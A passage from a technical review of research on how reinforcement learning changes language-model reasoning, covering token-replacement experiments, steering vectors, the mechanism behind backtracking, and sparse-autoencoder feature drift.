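| "Alright", then the base model's top token wherever the models differ | 14.7 | 36.7 | 0.51 |
| RL-REPLACE | 18.4 | 43.3 | 0.90 |
| RL model | 19.3 | 40.0 | 1 |

The 95% confidence interval for RL-REPLACE's recovery fraction is wide, from 0.77 to 1.09, but other tests gave similar results. On MATH-500, the fraction was 1.07 for this pair, 0.89 for Qwen3-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.2-3B.

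"Alright" is the RL model's usual first word, and RL-REPLACE began every answer with it. Forcing that word alone recovers about a third of the gain. This share is uncertain, since it halves when the forced opening is "Alright, I", and the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. There is stronger evidence that the later tokens help, because RL-REPLACE scores 5.2 points higher than forcing "Alright" alone, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.6.

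Wherever the models differ, RL-REPLACE stops sampling tokens at random and uses the RL model's choice. Using the base model's top token at those positions instead tests the effect of not sampling at random, which accounts for 1.5 of the 5.2 points. The other 3.7 come from the RL model's choice of token.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL merely makes the base model favour its most likely answers. Power sampling does this without training, by aiming to draw whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. An answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Power sampling recovered 18 to 27% of the gain on MATH-500 across the three pairs, but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. It also nearly doubled the share of AIME answers that never reached a result, so the sampling method may partly explain the lack of consistent improvement there.

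### One replaced word

One 2025 AIME problem is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The base model solved it in none of its 16 attempts, RL-REPLACE in 10 and the RL model in 15.

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two lines. Pairs on one line have the form (3k, 4k), with k running from −25 to 25, which makes 51. Pairs on the other have the form (−2m, 3m), with m running from −33 to 33, which makes 67. In an answer that Zhang and colleagues print, RL-REPLACE adds these to get 118. The base model's most likely next token is then the mark that begins a new section heading, but the RL model's is "Wait". RL-REPLACE continues with "Wait", checks whether the two lines share a solution, finds that (0, 0) lies on both, and subtracts 1 to get the correct answer, 117. The base model wrote most of this check,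 although two of its own attempts had ended at 118.

The answer contains 83 other tokens from the RL model, and Zhang and colleagues don't report undoing only the change to "Wait", so the example illustrates how one token can change the result but doesn't measure that token's effect. "Wait" doesn't always help. In an answer to a geometry problem, the same replacement led to a passage questioning an unjustified assumption, but the rest of the answer still relied on that assumption and reached the wrong result.

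### Swapping in both directions

*Sparse but Critical* tested the later tokens for necessity as well as sufficiency. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL versions. SimpleRL used GRPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that gives unlikely tokens more room to rise and drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 0.69 for predictions with no overlap:

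JS = ½ KL(base ‖ M) + ½ KL(RL ‖ M), where M is the average of the two distributions

On AIME answers written by the RL model, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model shifted many more positions.

In this intervention, called cross-sampling, one model writes until the divergence exceeds a threshold, the other model supplies a single token, and then the first model resumes. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that had to change to raise the base model to about the RL model's score, or to lower the RL model to about the base model's score. This count excludes swaps that left the token unchanged.

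| RL run and test | Base (%) | RL (%) | RL tokens put into base answers | Base tokens put into RL answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2 | 25.5 | 38 (3.9%) | 29 (5.0%) |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3 | 12.7 | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2 | 44.8 | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5.0 | 32.0 | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

Accuracy rose or fell smoothly as the number of swaps grew, so no single token accounts for the gain. The stronger RL run also needed several times as many swaps. "A few tokens" can therefore mean about 250 per answer, the number RL-REPLACE changed.

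### Why some of the recovery is guaranteed

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* that replacing 1 to 4% of the base model's tokens reproduced the RL model's MATH-500 score exactly in all four pairs of models they tested. But each model always wrote its most likely token, so using the RL model's token wherever the two differed was guaranteed to reproduce the RL model's answer word for word. The exact match therefore isn't evidence about how RL works.

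Random sampling weakens this guarantee without removing it. *Sparse but Critical* proves a bound for a version of cross-sampling that swaps wherever the KL divergence exceeds a threshold ε:

KL(mixed answers ‖ RL answers) ≤ ε × (average number of positions not swapped)

The divergence between whole answers is a sum over positions. Swapped positions add nothing, and every other position adds at most ε. With ε = 0.03 and 1,000 unswapped positions, the bound is 30, which is too loose to be useful. But the models usually differ by far less than the threshold at those positions. If the average were 0.0001, the total would be 0.1, and a standard inequality would then limit the difference in accuracy to √(0.1/2), or about 22 points. The same reasoning applies when base tokens go into RL answers. It is therefore unsurprising that enough swaps turn one model's score into the other's, but the small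 number needed is informative.

RL-REPLACE has less of this problem because it draws 96% of its tokens from the base model's more varied probabilities. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the RL model has an interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. The figure was 61.5% when one of the two models was chosen at random to write each whole answer, in proportions that matched RL-REPLACE's single-attempt accuracy. It therefore seems possible to get much of RL's accuracy gain without all of its loss of variety, though RL-REPLACE has to run both models at every token.

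### Random positions and uncertain positions

*Sparse but Critical* found minimal improvement from taking RL tokens at random positions, and *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from the same Alibaba team, found that accuracy rose much more slowly than with chosen positions. Most random swaps insert the token the base model would have written anyway, which weakens this control. If the models differ at 4% of positions, swapping a random 4% changes only about 0.16% of the tokens, or 10 in a 6,000-token answer.

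Uncertain positions do much better, provided the RL model supplies the token. Akgül and colleagues took the RL model's token wherever the base model's entropy was above a fixed level. This affected 1.2 to 8.3% of tokens, matched the RL score in one pair, came close in another and gave substantial improvements in the other two. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compared entropy with KL divergence and with a signed difference for the token that the base model had just drawn:

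Δ = log p_RL(token) − log p_base(token)

Replacing about 10% of tokens, chosen for their strongly negative Δ, was enough to match the RL model's accuracy on AIME 2024. Choosing by KL divergence took more replacements, and choosing by entropy took more still. Δ does better partly because it depends on which token the base model actually drew. If the RL model also favours that token, the Δ rule keeps it, whereas the other two rules can still replace it.

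The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where the models differ. Zhang and colleagues compared the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence to the rest. Given one position from each group, the base model's entropy was higher at the high-divergence position about 95% of the time. But applying power sampling only where a predictor expected a large divergence left AIME accuracy at 9.8%, about the same as the base model's. Uncertainty also doesn't account for every difference, since *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO changed some predictions about which the base model had been confident.

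The choice of token needs a control too. Akgül and colleagues replaced the RL model's token with a random one from the base model's top 20, and accuracy was no better than the base model's. A random token from the top 20 may simply be a mistake, so the base model's top token is a fairer substitute. In RL-REPLACE, it gave less than a third of the later tokens' benefit.

### Where the borrowed tokens fall, and what they are

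After the first word, RL-REPLACE's borrowed tokens are spread throughout the answer. They make up 6.0% of the first tenth, 3.1% of the eighth tenth and 3.8% of the last. The average divergence in *Sparse but Critical* is also highest near the start and rises slightly at the end, where the model states its result.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, found a much stronger concentration. The 1% of tokens with the greatest disagreement clustered about 5% of the way into the answer, and after the first 20% they were little more common than expected by chance. A simple classifier labelled 14% of these tokens as planning words, compared with 2% of all tokens. However, the paper compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a reasoning model with 8 billion, so the results mix the effect of training with that of size.

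The borrowed tokens in RL-REPLACE look much more ordinary. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 of them, taken from correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About 75% were everyday wording changes, and 12% switched into or out of mathematical notation. Numbers made up 2.2%, and opening or pausing words such as "Alright" and "Wait" another 2.1%. Frequency doesn't measure importance, because correcting one number can fix a solution, while changing "perhaps" to "maybe" probably does nothing. None of these studies reverted the replacements one type at a time, so it is unclear which types produce the gain.

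Zhang and colleagues tested whether the visible signs of reflection are enough to improve accuracy. The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, and the base model 0.3 times. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" when it started a new heading straight after a formula cut its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Forcing it whenever "Wait" was among the base model's top five tokens lowered accuracy to 6.3%. The RL model's improvement must therefore come at least partly from writing "Wait" at useful points, from the other changes around it, or from both.

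### Why the opening can look like the whole difference

Wang and colleagues found that the base and RL models differ most at the first two tokens, and that on MATH-500 the opening accounts for nearly all of the gain. The first finding is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results. RL-REPLACE replaced the first token in every answer but only about 4% of the tokens after it. If all the differences were equally large, the average difference would be about 25 times as large at the first token as at later positions. But an average answer has 6,217 tokens, so about 249 of its 250 replacements come after the first token.

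The disagreement about accuracy is harder to resolve. Zhang and colleagues tested openings only on AIME, where Wang and colleagues' cue also recovered just 0.5 to 0.6 of the gain for Olmo-3-7B. Zhang and colleagues' base model, Qwen3-4B, is close to the one for which the cue fell short even on MATH-500. But the cue recovered nearly all the gain on AIME for Qwen3-14B, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain the disagreement alone. Training may matter, since the two groups trained on different problems, Zhang and colleagues for 460 steps and Wang and colleagues for 300.

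The prompts also differ. Zhang and colleagues trained with a prompt requiring a line marked "Answer:" and tested with one requiring a boxed result. Under the test prompt, the base model's most likely first word was usually "To" or "Assistant", the latter as if continuing a chat transcript. Part of the benefit of "Alright" may come from preventing these openings. Running both the opening test and RL-REPLACE on one pair of models, with the same prompt, on MATH-500 and AIME would show how much of the disagreement remains when the setups match.

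### From few tokens to few computations

In an online summary of *Sparse but Critical*, the team concludes that RL is "less like rewriting the model" than like making sparse changes to its next-token predictions at certain positions. This reasonably describes the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that RL changed only a few internal computations, because every layer contributes to every prediction.

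Suppose RL changes all 28 layers of a model so that each adds 0.1 to the logit of "Wait" relative to the main alternative, at every position in the text. The total shift is 2.8, ignoring the rescaling before the output. Where the base model gave "Wait" a 20% chance and the alternative 80%, the chances roughly reverse. Where the alternative had a 99.995% chance, it still has about 99.92%. Comparing the two models' outputs would show a change at a few uncertain positions and almost nothing elsewhere, even though every layer's contribution had changed at every position.

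The training process also tends to produce this pattern. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* derives how strongly one token pushes on the logits during DAPO training:

size of the push = 2 |w| (1 − p)

Here p is the token's current probability, and w combines the answer's advantage with a correction for how much the model has changed since it wrote the answer. The formula follows from the way logits become probabilities. The push on the chosen token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, and the pushes on all the other logits add up to an equal push in the opposite direction. For the same w, the push is therefore 800 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.2 as for one with a probability of 0.999. This is only the push at the output, which training then passes back through the network to adjust weights in every layer.

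*Sparse but Critical* also offers evidence from the weights. It divides the total absolute change in the weights by the sum of their total absolute sizes before and after training. For Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio was 0.0014 after RL and 0.0035 after supervised fine-tuning, which the paper takes as support for "sparse and targeted parameter adjustments". But the ratio measures the size of the change without showing how concentrated it is. Increasing every weight by 0.29% would give about 0.0014, and so would only setting a typical 0.29% of the weights to zero.

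Akgül and colleagues note that sparse token changes could come from a complex distributed computation. To test this, they trained a LoRA adapter on 100 problems to copy the RL model's predictions. The adapter had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model, and it matched the RL model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K in all four pairs. This is good evidence that a simple change to the weights can reproduce the gain. However, the adapter modifies attention in every layer, so the change is not confined to one place. And because the adapter learned by imitation, RL itself may have changed the weights differently.

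They then trained similar adapters without RL, using the base model's answers to 50 problems. At high-entropy positions, the training made tokens from correct answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely. At all other positions, it penalised any departure from the base model's predictions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 58.6% to 70.6%, compared with 65.6% and 73.2% for two published RL versions. Although the method targets a small share of the tokens, it changes attention in every layer.

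## Steering a base model into reasoning, and the case of backtracking

In the token-swapping experiments, the RL model supplied the words that raised the score. If the base model already has the skills and RL only teaches it when to use them, the base model should write similar words itself when steered in the right direction at the right moment. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, using nine pairs of base and reasoning models. In the four pairs where RL alone had produced the reasoning model, steering the base model recovered an average of about 76% of the reasoning model's gain over the base model. Steering recovered far less in another four pairs, where the reasoning model had been trained by distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers. They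 conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation gives it new ones. The October 2025 version of the paper made the "when" claim about reasoning models in general.

### Building the difference from parts

The first part is a list of reasoning behaviours taken from the reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues gave this model 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, and averaged its activations over each sentence it wrote. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. The dictionaries they chose have only 5 to 15 features, compared with the many thousands researchers often use, and at most three features are active in any sentence. Another language model read the sentences that activated each feature most and named the feature. The ten categories for the 7-billion-parameter RL model include "Listing Given Data",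 "Recalling Standard Equations" and "Performing Calculation Steps".

The names seem reasonable. A person who labelled 15 categories for the same model without seeing the names agreed fully on eight and partly on six. The evidence that the categories are stable is weaker. When the autoencoder was retrained from five random starts, 93% of features matched, counting a cosine similarity above 0.7 as a match (1 means two vectors point the same way). But the paper reports that different categories in one dictionary usually had similarities near 1, so even unrelated features might pass as matches.

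The second part is a steering vector for each category, which acts inside the base model. The reasoning model first writes solutions to 9,794 questions. The base model reads them, and the experimenters mark every token that differs from its own top prediction. At each marked token, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activation and assigns a category. Training then adjusts that category's vector so that the base model becomes more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. The base model's own weights stay fixed. The vector enters the residual stream a little over a third of the way up the layers:

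steered activation = h + α(h, c) × V_c

Here h is the base model's activation, V_c is the vector for category c, and α is a strength that a small network computes from h. For the 1.5-billion-parameter RL pair, the ten vectors contain 15,360 numbers in total, and the small network has about 790,000 parameters.

The third part is the rule for when to steer, which requires running the reasoning model alongside the base model at every token. If their top predictions match, the procedure writes that token. If they differ, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, the procedure adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, and the base model's new top prediction becomes the next token. This hybrid model steered 5 to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs.

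### RL and distillation compared

The RL models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models. The distilled models learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The ninth model, QwQ-32B, went through supervised training and then RL. Venhoff and colleagues tested every pair on GSM8K, MATH-500 and another 1,000 problems from the same source as MATH-500, none of which they had used to train the vectors. The table gives the recovery fractions.

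| Base model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
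| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Both | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The share of the gain that steering recovers, 76% on average, differs greatly between small and large models. For the two larger RL pairs, steering recovers only about half of the gain on the harder problems. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-32B scores 61.1% alone, 81.8% with steering and 95.8% after RL, so the vectors and the timing rule leave 14 points unreproduced. The paper's 11% average for distillation includes QwQ-32B, but the four purely distilled models average 8.5%.

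The best evidence for the contrast comes from the three reasoning models that share Qwen2.5-32B as their base. All three score between 95% and 99% on MATH-500, so they have nearly the same gain to recover, yet steering reaches 81.8% for the RL model and about 66% for each of the others. The comparison at 1.5 billion parameters is less controlled, because the distilled model started from a version of Qwen already specialised in mathematics.

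Low recovery is less clearly a sign of new mechanisms. The distilled models imitate another model's style, and their hybrids had to steer 12 to 24% of tokens. A handful of vectors may be too few to reproduce so many changes, even if each is shallow. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures could reflect limits of their method.

The prompts also affect the size of the gap. The base and hybrid models are given only "Answer the following question", while the RL models are given their training template and an instruction to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues chose the minimal prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. But it seems to lower the larger base model's scores. That model scores 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 71.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and also scores lower on both sets of MATH problems. If a better prompt would raise the base score,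 then part of the gap that the vectors close comes from the missing instruction rather than from RL.

### How much help comes from the trained model?

A rough count suggests that a few vectors, applied now and then, could carry enough information to produce correct answers by themselves, though Venhoff and colleagues argue that they can't. In a 1,000-token answer with 60 steered tokens and ten categories, each choice of category carries up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, or about 200 bits in total. The choice of which tokens to steer carries up to another 330 bits, while specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. These are upper limits, and the vectors are unlikely to encode answers this way, but the small number of interventions doesn't rule out substantial help.

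The rule for when to steer is a more realistic concern, because applying it requires the RL model to compute its own next token at every position. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, and the RL model would write 56. Because the two disagree, the base model gets a push just as it is about to make a mistake. A push away from its first choice may be enough, since Wang and colleagues found that the RL model's top token is usually among the base model's top three. In such a case, the RL model has done the arithmetic, and the timing of the push has given the base model much of the result.

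Four controls show that disagreement alone isn't enough. Venhoff and colleagues ran them on the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter RL pairs, where the full method recovers 0.77 of the gain across GSM8K and MATH-500:

- Random directions of the same length, applied at the right tokens, made both models worse than the base, with recovery fractions of −0.28 and −0.13.
- Learned vectors from randomly chosen categories recovered between 0.20 and 0.28.
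- When both the directions and the categories were random and only the trained strengths remained, the fractions were −0.08 and −0.01.
- Steering at random tokens gave −0.08 for the smaller model and 0.28 for the larger.

So the choice of vector matters as well as the timing. But a random vector may push the model towards nonsense, which makes it a poor test of whether the RL model's disagreement reveals the right token. A closer control would use no steering and output the base model's second choice whenever the two models disagree. An even more informative test would remove the RL model and train a classifier on the base model's activations to choose when to steer and which category to use. If recovery stayed near 0.77, the base model would already contain the timing information, and RL would only have to connect it to the output.

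Choosing when to intervene may be easier than choosing what to write, since the base model's own uncertainty is a good guide to the right moments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right token at those moments "remains hard". This suggests that RL teaches the model at least as much about what to write as about when to intervene. The category vectors don't settle the question, because their training used the RL model's tokens as targets and may have captured some information about what to write.

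In an earlier version of the method, the trained model also scored several candidate continuations for each token, according to Nasvytis (2025) in *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'*. The current procedure omits this step, so its results are easier to credit to the base model.

One printed solution shows how hard it is to separate the two contributions. The problem asks for the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model alone gets it wrong. The steered 32-billion-parameter model first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, then tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and gets the correct answer, 17. But the solution never derives those three numbers, and the RL model's predictions could have triggered steering at each of them.

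### Vectors with no timing rule

If RL mainly taught timing, vectors without a timing rule should do poorly. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train one constant vector per layer, which was added to the base model at every token. The steered model runs without any input from a trained model. Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each trained and tested on the same dataset (GSM8K or MATH), the vectors recovered 80% to 116% of the gain from training all the weights.

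Much of that gain probably comes from changes in how the model presents its answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B starts at 0.6% on GSM8K in this study, where the reward requires a boxed answer, but Venhoff and colleagues measured the same base model at 51.9% with a different prompt and a more flexible grader. Using 51.9% as the starting point lowers that model's recovery fraction from 0.94 to about 0.81. This correction is rough because the two groups used different test setups, but the remaining gain is still large and requires no outside signal for when to steer.

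A constant vector can have well-timed effects because the base model responds to it differently at different tokens. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it acts almost directly on the logits and can't alter any earlier computation. On six mathematics benchmarks, it closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully trained one. Although the vector is the same at every token, its effect is greatest at the first, where the model's prediction is still uncertain and the vector raises the probability of "To".

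Adding "To" to the prompt of the unmodified base model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. Wang and colleagues' best opening raised the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 by only about 3 points, so the benefit of an opening depends on the prompt and the benchmark. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" and closed a much smaller part of the gap.

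In both models, a vector at the second-to-last layer worked better than one at the last layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the earlier vector works mostly through the final MLP and barely changes the attention pattern. Besides "To", it favours words that continue the working, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too soon.

Vectors at many other layers also recovered a substantial part of the gain, seemingly in different ways. When Sinii and colleagues traced the effect of an early vector through the network, it was nearly orthogonal to the vectors they had trained for later layers. Since adding a vector at any of several layers can improve the model, success at one layer is poor evidence that ordinary RL makes its change there.

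These experiments support the view that the base model already has much of what it needs, but they don't prove it. The first paper explicitly assumes that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. This is plausible, because a constant vector has far less room to encode a new skill than billions of weights do. But a vector trained with RL may interact with later layers in new ways.

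### Where the decision to write "Wait" happens

The remark in the printed solution that its first result seemed too low is an example of backtracking, in which a model stops partway, often with "Wait" or "Actually", and revises an earlier step. Backtracking is common in reasoning models, and many researchers think it helps raise these models' scores. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), for instance, write that it appears to contribute substantially.

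A first reason for doubt is that none of Venhoff and colleagues' lists of categories for the three smaller RL models includes backtracking. The list for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model does, under the name "Reevaluation Signals", and the sentence that activates that category most is "Wait, but wait." Its absence from the RL models' lists is only suggestive, because a rare behaviour may not get its own category when there are ten. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* found backtracking in just 3 to 10% of reasoning steps.

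The same paper trained probes to predict whether the next step would backtrack. The best probe caught 47% of upcoming backtracking steps, with false alarms on 5% of the other steps, and probes on the activations did better than predictions from the visible text. A probe can't show that the model uses this information. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also intervened on the internal states. It used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, to compare Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some features active just before "wait" predicted the word, and changing them altered how the model went on to reason.

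*Backtracking is Decorative*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether RL models are more accurate because they backtrack. It finds that the change of course is set inside the model before the model writes the interrupting word. Removing the internal signal behind this change roughly halved the rate of backtracking but didn't change accuracy. This held in several model families, on mathematics and on other kinds of reasoning.

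The paper then maps the full circuit in one model and divides it into four parts:

1. a sensor, which provides one of the two inputs to the decision;
2. an evaluator, which provides the other by tracking whether the solution so far is correct;
3. a gate, which combines the two;
4. an actuator, which produces "Wait" or a similar word.

The sensor, the evaluator and the actuator already exist in the base model, and RL adds the gate. How the gate combines its inputs varies by domain. The researchers registered a framework in advance, which is good protection against explanations made up to fit the results, and it correctly predicted the sign of the combination in every domain they tested.

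The gate is also the least local part. Steering along a few directions in the residual stream couldn't reproduce it, but intervening along many directions at once did. So even for a behaviour with an identifiable circuit, the part that RL contributed was spread across many directions, and the parts that were easier to isolate came from pretraining.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, Ward and colleagues computed a backtracking direction from the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Adding this direction made a distilled reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The base model apparently has the representation but lacks the link that turns it into backtracking. Since the reasoning model was trained by distillation, the result doesn't show that RL would build the same link.

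Steering with a few vectors recovered much of the accuracy gain in the studies by Venhoff's and Sinii's groups, but steering along a few directions did not recover the backtracking gate. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that the rise in accuracy and the rise in backtracking can be separate effects of the same training. A behaviour that appears with RL may therefore not be what raises the score, even if researchers can trace its mechanism.

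### How decorative is it?

"Decorative" is a strong word for backtracking when the experiment removed only half of it. The remaining half could include most of the useful cases. A small benefit would also be hard to detect. If backtracking added 6 points to accuracy and the intervention removed half of that, accuracy would fall by 3 points, which a test of 500 problems could easily miss. The same result in several model families makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The model might also need to correct its mistakes but be able to do so without writing "Wait".

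The correlation between backtracking and accuracy tells us little, because it is negative in one study and positive in another. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems. On AIME 2024, backtracking, under one intermediate definition, appeared in 77 to 80% of correct answers and 98 to 99% of wrong ones, and it started later in the wrong ones. Harder problems probably cause both the errors and the backtracking. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in its activations without writing the steps out, and found 34% higher accuracy on questions where the model revised its answer. The paper attributes this to the revision, but it compares different questions rather than the same question with and without backtracking.

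There is better evidence that "Wait" can help when there is an error to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models fix mistakes already present in their answers. Adding "Wait" raised the score of DeepSeek-V3, a model without special reasoning training, from 0.57 to 0.90, almost matching the 0.91 of the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off rose from 0.12 to 0.87. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, however, forcing "Wait" into ordinary AIME answers by a fixed rule lowered accuracy. The benchmark adds the word after a known mistake, whereas the fixed rule may interrupt a correct step. The benchmark therefore shows that models can use the prompt to reconsider, but not how often reconsidering decides the result of a normal answer.

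Backtracking might also matter during training and become unnecessary afterwards. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained models on two puzzles, Sudoku and CountDown, and found that backtracking helped on one but not the other. When RL followed, models that had learned to backtrack developed new, efficient strategies. Removing the signal from a finished model can't show whether backtracking helped during training. To test that, experimenters would have to suppress backtracking from the first step of RL and see whether the score still rises as much.

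## Formatting features in a small mathematics model

Steering and backtracking studies usually begin with a behaviour the researchers have already chosen. Du and colleagues instead began by listing the features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model trained with GRPO on mathematics, and then measured how active each one was before, during and after RL. RL mostly strengthened features connected with formatting. Adding those features to the model as it was before RL raised its score as much as RL did, but most of that gain came from answers that the grading program could now read.

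### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z, with one number for each feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

In this model h has 1,536 numbers and z has 12,288. Each row of W_enc measures how well h matches one feature. TopK keeps the 32 largest results and sets the others to zero. Column f of W_dec is the direction of feature f, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is a sum of 32 directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error |h − ĥ|² small. Some SAEs penalize the features' total strength instead of fixing how many to keep.

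This procedure does not specify what an SAE feature should mean, so researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the tokens on which it is most active.

### Why a new dictionary for each checkpoint misleads

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) followed features through training with a series of SAEs, one for each checkpoint. But the numbering of features is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in the next, or to nothing.

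Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much SAE features differ between training runs when the model doesn't change. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, but with different random starting values. They matched the features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, and counted a pair as the same feature if its similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of features met this threshold in Pythia-160M, a very small model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B. SAEs with the TopK rule depended more on the starting values than SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

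Starting each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE keeps the feature numbering, but retraining can still move the features. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* found this movement even when retraining an SAE on activations from a frozen model. Movement between two checkpoints' SAEs therefore combines the effects of RL and retraining. A low reconstruction error doesn't rule out the retraining effect. According to *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, when compute is limited, the error can appear to have leveled off while feature directions from different runs are barely more similar than random ones.

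Du and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. For each layer they study, they pool activations from the original model and all the RL checkpoints, train one SAE on the pool, and freeze it. They define the drift of a feature as the change in its average activation:

Δ_f = average of z_f at the checkpoint − average of z_f before RL

The main run has 13 checkpoints, saved every 50 steps from step 0 to step 600. Because column f is the same direction at every checkpoint, any drift on identical text must come from changes in the model. Pooling the checkpoints also gives a feature that appears late in training some chance of getting its own column, which it wouldn't have in an SAE trained only on the original model.

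Independent work supports using one dictionary. *SAEPO* (2026) trained an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on ordinary web text, then gave the model identical mathematics and programming answers before and after RL. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well after RL, and the most frequently active features overlapped substantially. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, likewise proposes that a model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning but their distribution shifts.

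Du and colleagues' own dictionary is stable but quite incomplete. It fails to explain 52% of the variance in the activations at the start of training and 54% at the end. The small rise suggests that RL didn't break the SAE, but the drift measure would miss any change in the unexplained half.

### What moved

The main analysis uses layer 27 of a 28-layer model, next to the output. Only a few features change much. One of the strengthened features is active on arithmetic operators, another at the edges of blocks of mathematical notation, and others at paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. The weakened features include one for the things and units mentioned in the problem and one for the text that connects steps.

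Du and colleagues checked this pattern by looking for features whose average activation rose with the reward during training. They again found paragraph breaks, line breaks and step markers, with correlations of up to 0.93. This check is weak because any feature whose activation rises steadily over 13 checkpoints will correlate with a reward that is also rising. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a related problem, in which features that separate high-reward from low-reward text may track how complete a solution is rather than the quality of its reasoning.

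About 86% of the total strengthening had happened by step 50, the first checkpoint after the start. The set of active features changed more slowly. By the end, its overlap with the original set was 0.716 (features active in both sets divided by features active in either). If the two sets are the same size, about 83% of the originally active features were still active.

Other RL algorithms moved the main features in the same directions, but their effects on the rest were only partly similar. Across four algorithms, the average rank correlation between the full lists of drifts was 0.42. The features that GRPO and the older REINFORCE algorithm weakened most overlapped by 0.61, while the ones they strengthened most overlapped by only 0.28. The general finding that formatting features grow is therefore better supported than any particular list of features. Formatting features also grew in models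 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, although the ablation experiments on those models were inconclusive.

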